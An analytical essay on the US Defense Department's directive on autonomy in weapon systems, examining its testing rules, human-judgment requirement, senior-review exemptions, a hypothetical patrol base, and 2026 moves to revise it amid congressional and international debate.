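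Developers of both kinds of weapon must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must test later changes to make sure critical safety features have not been weakened. If the software, mission, surroundings or targets of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially, officials must review it again. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. It reduces the risk that a gun will pass its review and later guard a base with unreviewed software, although officials still have to decide which changes are substantial.

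The rules for operators address some of the problems that Hawley found with Patriot. The controls have to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the tactical director needed to know this when he ordered the launchers to ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also highlights the duty to train operators and commanders to understand the limits of a system's autonomy. The services must certify that operators have had the training. Certification is weak evidence that an operator would question a wrong symbol, because the crews of 2003 had also completed their training.

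### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defence officials sometimes describe this as keeping a "human in the loop". Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase does not appear in the directive and that the drafters left it out on purpose.

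According to Horowitz, a person must make an informed decision before a weapon uses force, but that decision can come well before the shot. With the Phalanx gun, a commander authorises the defence of the ship and a sailor switches the gun to automatic. Horowitz also imagines a missile that uses image recognition to find its target after launch, when nobody can call it back. In his view, two people have exercised judgment: the commander who authorised the attack and the operator who launched the missile. His harder example is an uncrewed aircraft permitted to attack enemy bombers. The commander who sent it would be responsible for every missile it fired, even though he had not chosen the individual bombers.

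This argument is persuasive for a missile fired over open sea, where little changes in the minute between launch and impact, but less so for a gun that guards a village road all night. An officer who switches the gun on at dusk bases that decision on conditions at the time, and allied police may be on the road by ten o'clock.

The 2023 text partly deals with this by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. According to Scharre, the 2012 version limited only the time. He concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a weapon that engages targets across an entire valley for a week could comply if its commander intended that.

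The rule also doesn't define "appropriate." Flexible wording lets one rule cover a warship's gun and a patrol robot, but it can lose its meaning, as Hawley thought "positive human control" had with Patriot.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the 2023 revision removed several references to "loss of control". The clinic and Human Rights Watch prefer the word "control" because it covers the physical act of using or stopping a weapon as well as the judgment behind it. Horowitz answers that "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners favour, implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. He is right about those weapons, but they usually fly once and explode. A sentry gun can keep firing after its commander's judgment has proved wrong, so someone has to be physically able to stop it.

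### When the radio link fails

Under the 2012 version, if an uncrewed vehicle carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost its communications link, the weapon was not allowed to engage targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, but part of its effect remains, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and such weapons normally need approval from senior officials.

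The directive has no specific rule for autonomous weapons that lose their communications link. The closest is the general rule on time and area, which requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. Without a link it cannot get that input, so it must stop when it reaches a limit, but the directive allows it to keep firing until then. Designers must plan for lost links because the directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, but they can decide whether the weapon holds fire or continues.

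### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before troops use them in operations. The Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before the weapon enters service, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not behave as intended and that somebody will monitor it.

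Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and select only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

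The directive calls objects "materiel", which Scharre explains means equipment, not people. Scharre adds that the 2012 version drew the same line by excluding weapons that selected humans as targets. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still go through the tests and the ordinary legal review. Officials must also record why they consider a weapon exempt. Scharre says this step did not exist before 2023, so a weapon could have reached the troops without anyone asking whether it needed the senior review.

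Horowitz calls the review a simple checklist of standards that any weapon should meet, and stresses that it does not apply to research, prototypes or experiments. This exemption ends when soldiers use a prototype in operations, because the directive counts that as fielding. An army that sent a few experimental robots to a war, as the US Army did with SWORDS, would need the second approval if the robots chose their own targets. SWORDS would have been exempt because a person aimed and fired its gun.

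The deputy defence secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the waiver one of the significant loopholes kept from the 2012 version. SWORDS gives this criticism some support, since Fahey blamed its poor engineering on an urgent request. The Harvard clinic notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones against militants. It also wrote in 2023 that the senior review had apparently never been used. This is hard to check because the Pentagon discloses little about the process. If the clinic was right, nobody knew at the time how strict the reviewers would be.

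### Three machines at one base

Suppose a US patrol base in a counter-insurgency has a gun at the gate, a gun on the roof and a robot that patrols the fence. A soldier in a bunker aims and fires the gate gun using a camera. The roof gun finds and fires at drones by itself while a soldier watches and can press a button to stop it. The robot decides by itself which people are attackers and shoots them.

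| Machine | Who or what selects the target | Target | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate gun, remotely operated | The soldier | People and vehicles | No | It has no autonomous mode |
| Roof gun, operator-supervised | The software | Drones | No | It defends an occupied base and selects only objects |
| Patrol robot, autonomous | The software | People | Yes, before development and before fielding | No exemption covers weapons that select people |

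The gate gun stays exempt if its maker adds software that follows a man once the soldier has selected him, but not if the maker adds a night mode in which the gun selects intruders by itself. Scharre confirms that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review unless another exemption applies. The South Korean sentry gun, as Hilliker describes it, would therefore need the review if US forces adopted it, whichever mode its operators normally used.

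The roof gun is exempt because it protects a base with people in it against attacks that leave little time to react. If attackers reached the fence and the crew lowered the gun so that its software could select them too, it would no longer be exempt. The directive forbids commanders from using or modifying a weapon in this way without specific approval. During an assault, compliance depends on the crew's discipline, but a mechanical stop could prevent them from lowering the barrel that far.

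The exemption also no longer requires anyone to be near the gun. Under the 2012 version, Scharre explains, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand. The 2023 text allows people elsewhere to supervise a base's defensive gun over a network. Remote supervision makes it easier to cover a remote police post, but it removes a manual cut-off that still works when the software and radio have failed.

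A stop button would not exempt the patrol robot from the review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only attacks on objects. Replacing its bullets with sponge grenades would not exempt it either, because the exemption for non-lethal weapons excludes physical projectiles and human targets. The robot would count as semi-autonomous and need no review if its software proposed each target, a soldier selected it, and the builders had removed the autonomous mode. It would remain exempt even if the soldier approved every proposal within a second or two.

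The three officials could lawfully approve the patrol robot. At the launch of the 2023 text, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). In 2025 he wrote that a developer could more easily show that a weapon can identify enemy ships or aircraft than that it can tell whether a person is a combatant. Counter-insurgency mostly requires judging whether people are combatants, so a careful reviewer should find the robot very hard to approve.

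The distinction between objects and people protects people less than it seems to, because people travel in vehicles and aircraft. The British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18 were both materiel with crew aboard. Read literally, the exemption might also cover a supervised gun that fired by itself at cars speeding towards the gate, and Scharre includes vehicles among the permitted targets. A lawyer would probably object that shooting at an occupied car means shooting at the people inside. The directive does not settle this question, which is the most important one at a checkpoint.

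### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI in national security. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum required the defence secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still arguing in late July about what the update should contain. Three months after the deadline, the department appears not to have published a revised directive. It may have missed the date, or it may have approved a text without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Any account of the revision's changes would therefore be guesswork.

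Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January memo on AI strategy "apparently removed" the central requirement to allow appropriate human judgment. This reading is doubtful because a strategy memo does not normally cancel a directive. The president also ordered an update of the directive in June, which suggests that the department still treated it as in force.

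NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* states that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text requires tests of AI in weapons but leaves detailed methods to other guidance. It does not cover AI that advises people without being part of a weapon, such as a program that recommends targets to a headquarters. CSIS wants the update to treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring some of the most consequential military software under the directive. Tan argues for tighter definitions rather than an entirely new scheme.

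### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), to use the Pentagon's new secondary name, headed its strategy memo of 9 January "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The military argument for fielding autonomous weapons faster is more specific. Horowitz expects that in a western Pacific war, US forces would have to fight without reliable communications, as both sides in Ukraine often do, so a weapon that always needs its operator's approval would be useless much of the time. Delay can also lead to deaths at a base, as the refusal to send Tower 22 a better air defence system shows.

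Horowitz's article nevertheless gives little support for loosening the directive. He argues that the obstacle is myths about it, including the belief that it bans autonomous weapons, and that complying with it does not unduly burden a military service. If he is right, the Pentagon could speed up much of the work by explaining the existing rule to its officials. He was one of the people responsible for the 2023 text, so he has a reason to defend it, but he also wants more autonomous weapons sooner.

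The argument for speed is strongest for the counter-drone gun, which a patrol base needs most urgently, but that gun is already exempt from the senior review. Hegseth's November memo, which Vincent covered, is meant to speed up such equipment separately. Of the three machines, only the robot that selects people would arrive sooner if the review were removed. Insurgents can jam a control link too, but a base has cables, walls and soldiers who can fire by hand.

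### Senator Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) quotes its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and doubts that 90 days would allow enough analysis of the risks. He asked six sets of questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire on US troops, including attacks based on an AI program's recommendations?
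2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory?
3. How will it balance speed against enemy manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host US forces?
5. Have allies been told about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often?
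6. Who has the job of limiting and responding to civilian harm from these systems?

The letter's most original point is that the United States could lose its bases if an autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or villagers. The host government might close an airfield or forbid overflights. Enemies would then have a reason to provoke such an incident, as insurgents do in the Bigelow scenario that Hilliker cites. The danger is greater in a counter-insurgency, because the foreign army depends on the host government's police and on villagers' willingness to report bombs.

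Gallego had no revised text to criticise, so his letter shows only which questions a new directive should answer. Some evidence has since appeared that the Pentagon struggles to follow its existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service.

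Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The monitoring result is still worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for weapons. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. A faster process would leave those three people with less time for each project.

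### Congress, targeting doctrine and a new command

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have sponsored a bill on autonomous weapons. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder to change than the directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote. The bill's prospects have improved since Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A president who wants fewer barriers could still veto a bill.

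The dispute over limits also involves software suppliers. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its AI models in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

In April the Pentagon quietly approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines,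 but does not supply them.

The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine is less new than it seems, because Directive 3000.09 already allows a machine to start an engagement while a person monitors it, as with Phalanx. But the doctrine extends this arrangement from the defence of ships and bases to the selection of targets in general. People would then mainly monitor, which Hawley showed they do badly.

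A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it, so the department could change the practice without changing the directive.

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to nominate a commander by 7 January. The new command needs legislation, although the planners wrote in a memo of 30 November that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The memo's mission statement stresses speed, scale and cost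 and does not mention safety or testing, but the memo is only one page long, so the omission proves little. A single headquarters could spread the same drones, and any fault they share, through all the services, or it could ground every affected drone with one order. The outcome will depend partly on whether its commander has the kind of staff Gallego asked about.

### Israel's practice

Israel fights armed groups who live among civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, and it has long used remotely operated guns along the Gaza fence. Soldiers in a control room fire them, so the American directive would exempt these guns from senior review, like the gate gun. Israel does not appear to have published a comparable directive. Outsiders can find gaps in the Pentagon's text by applying it to an imaginary base, but most of what they know about Israeli practice comes from leaks, army statements and investigations.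 Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for example, refers to the organization's research on the automated digital tools Israel has used in Gaza.

The American directive would not necessarily have been stricter with Lavender, the best-known of these tools. Lavender marked people as suspected militants but did not fire at them, and the directive covers only weapons. A US headquarters could probably use a similar program without senior review, even if its officers checked each name only briefly. The law of war would still apply to every strike, as it does to Israel's.

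At UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Because the talks require every member state to agree, the delegates settled for two more years of work on proposals that may not be binding.
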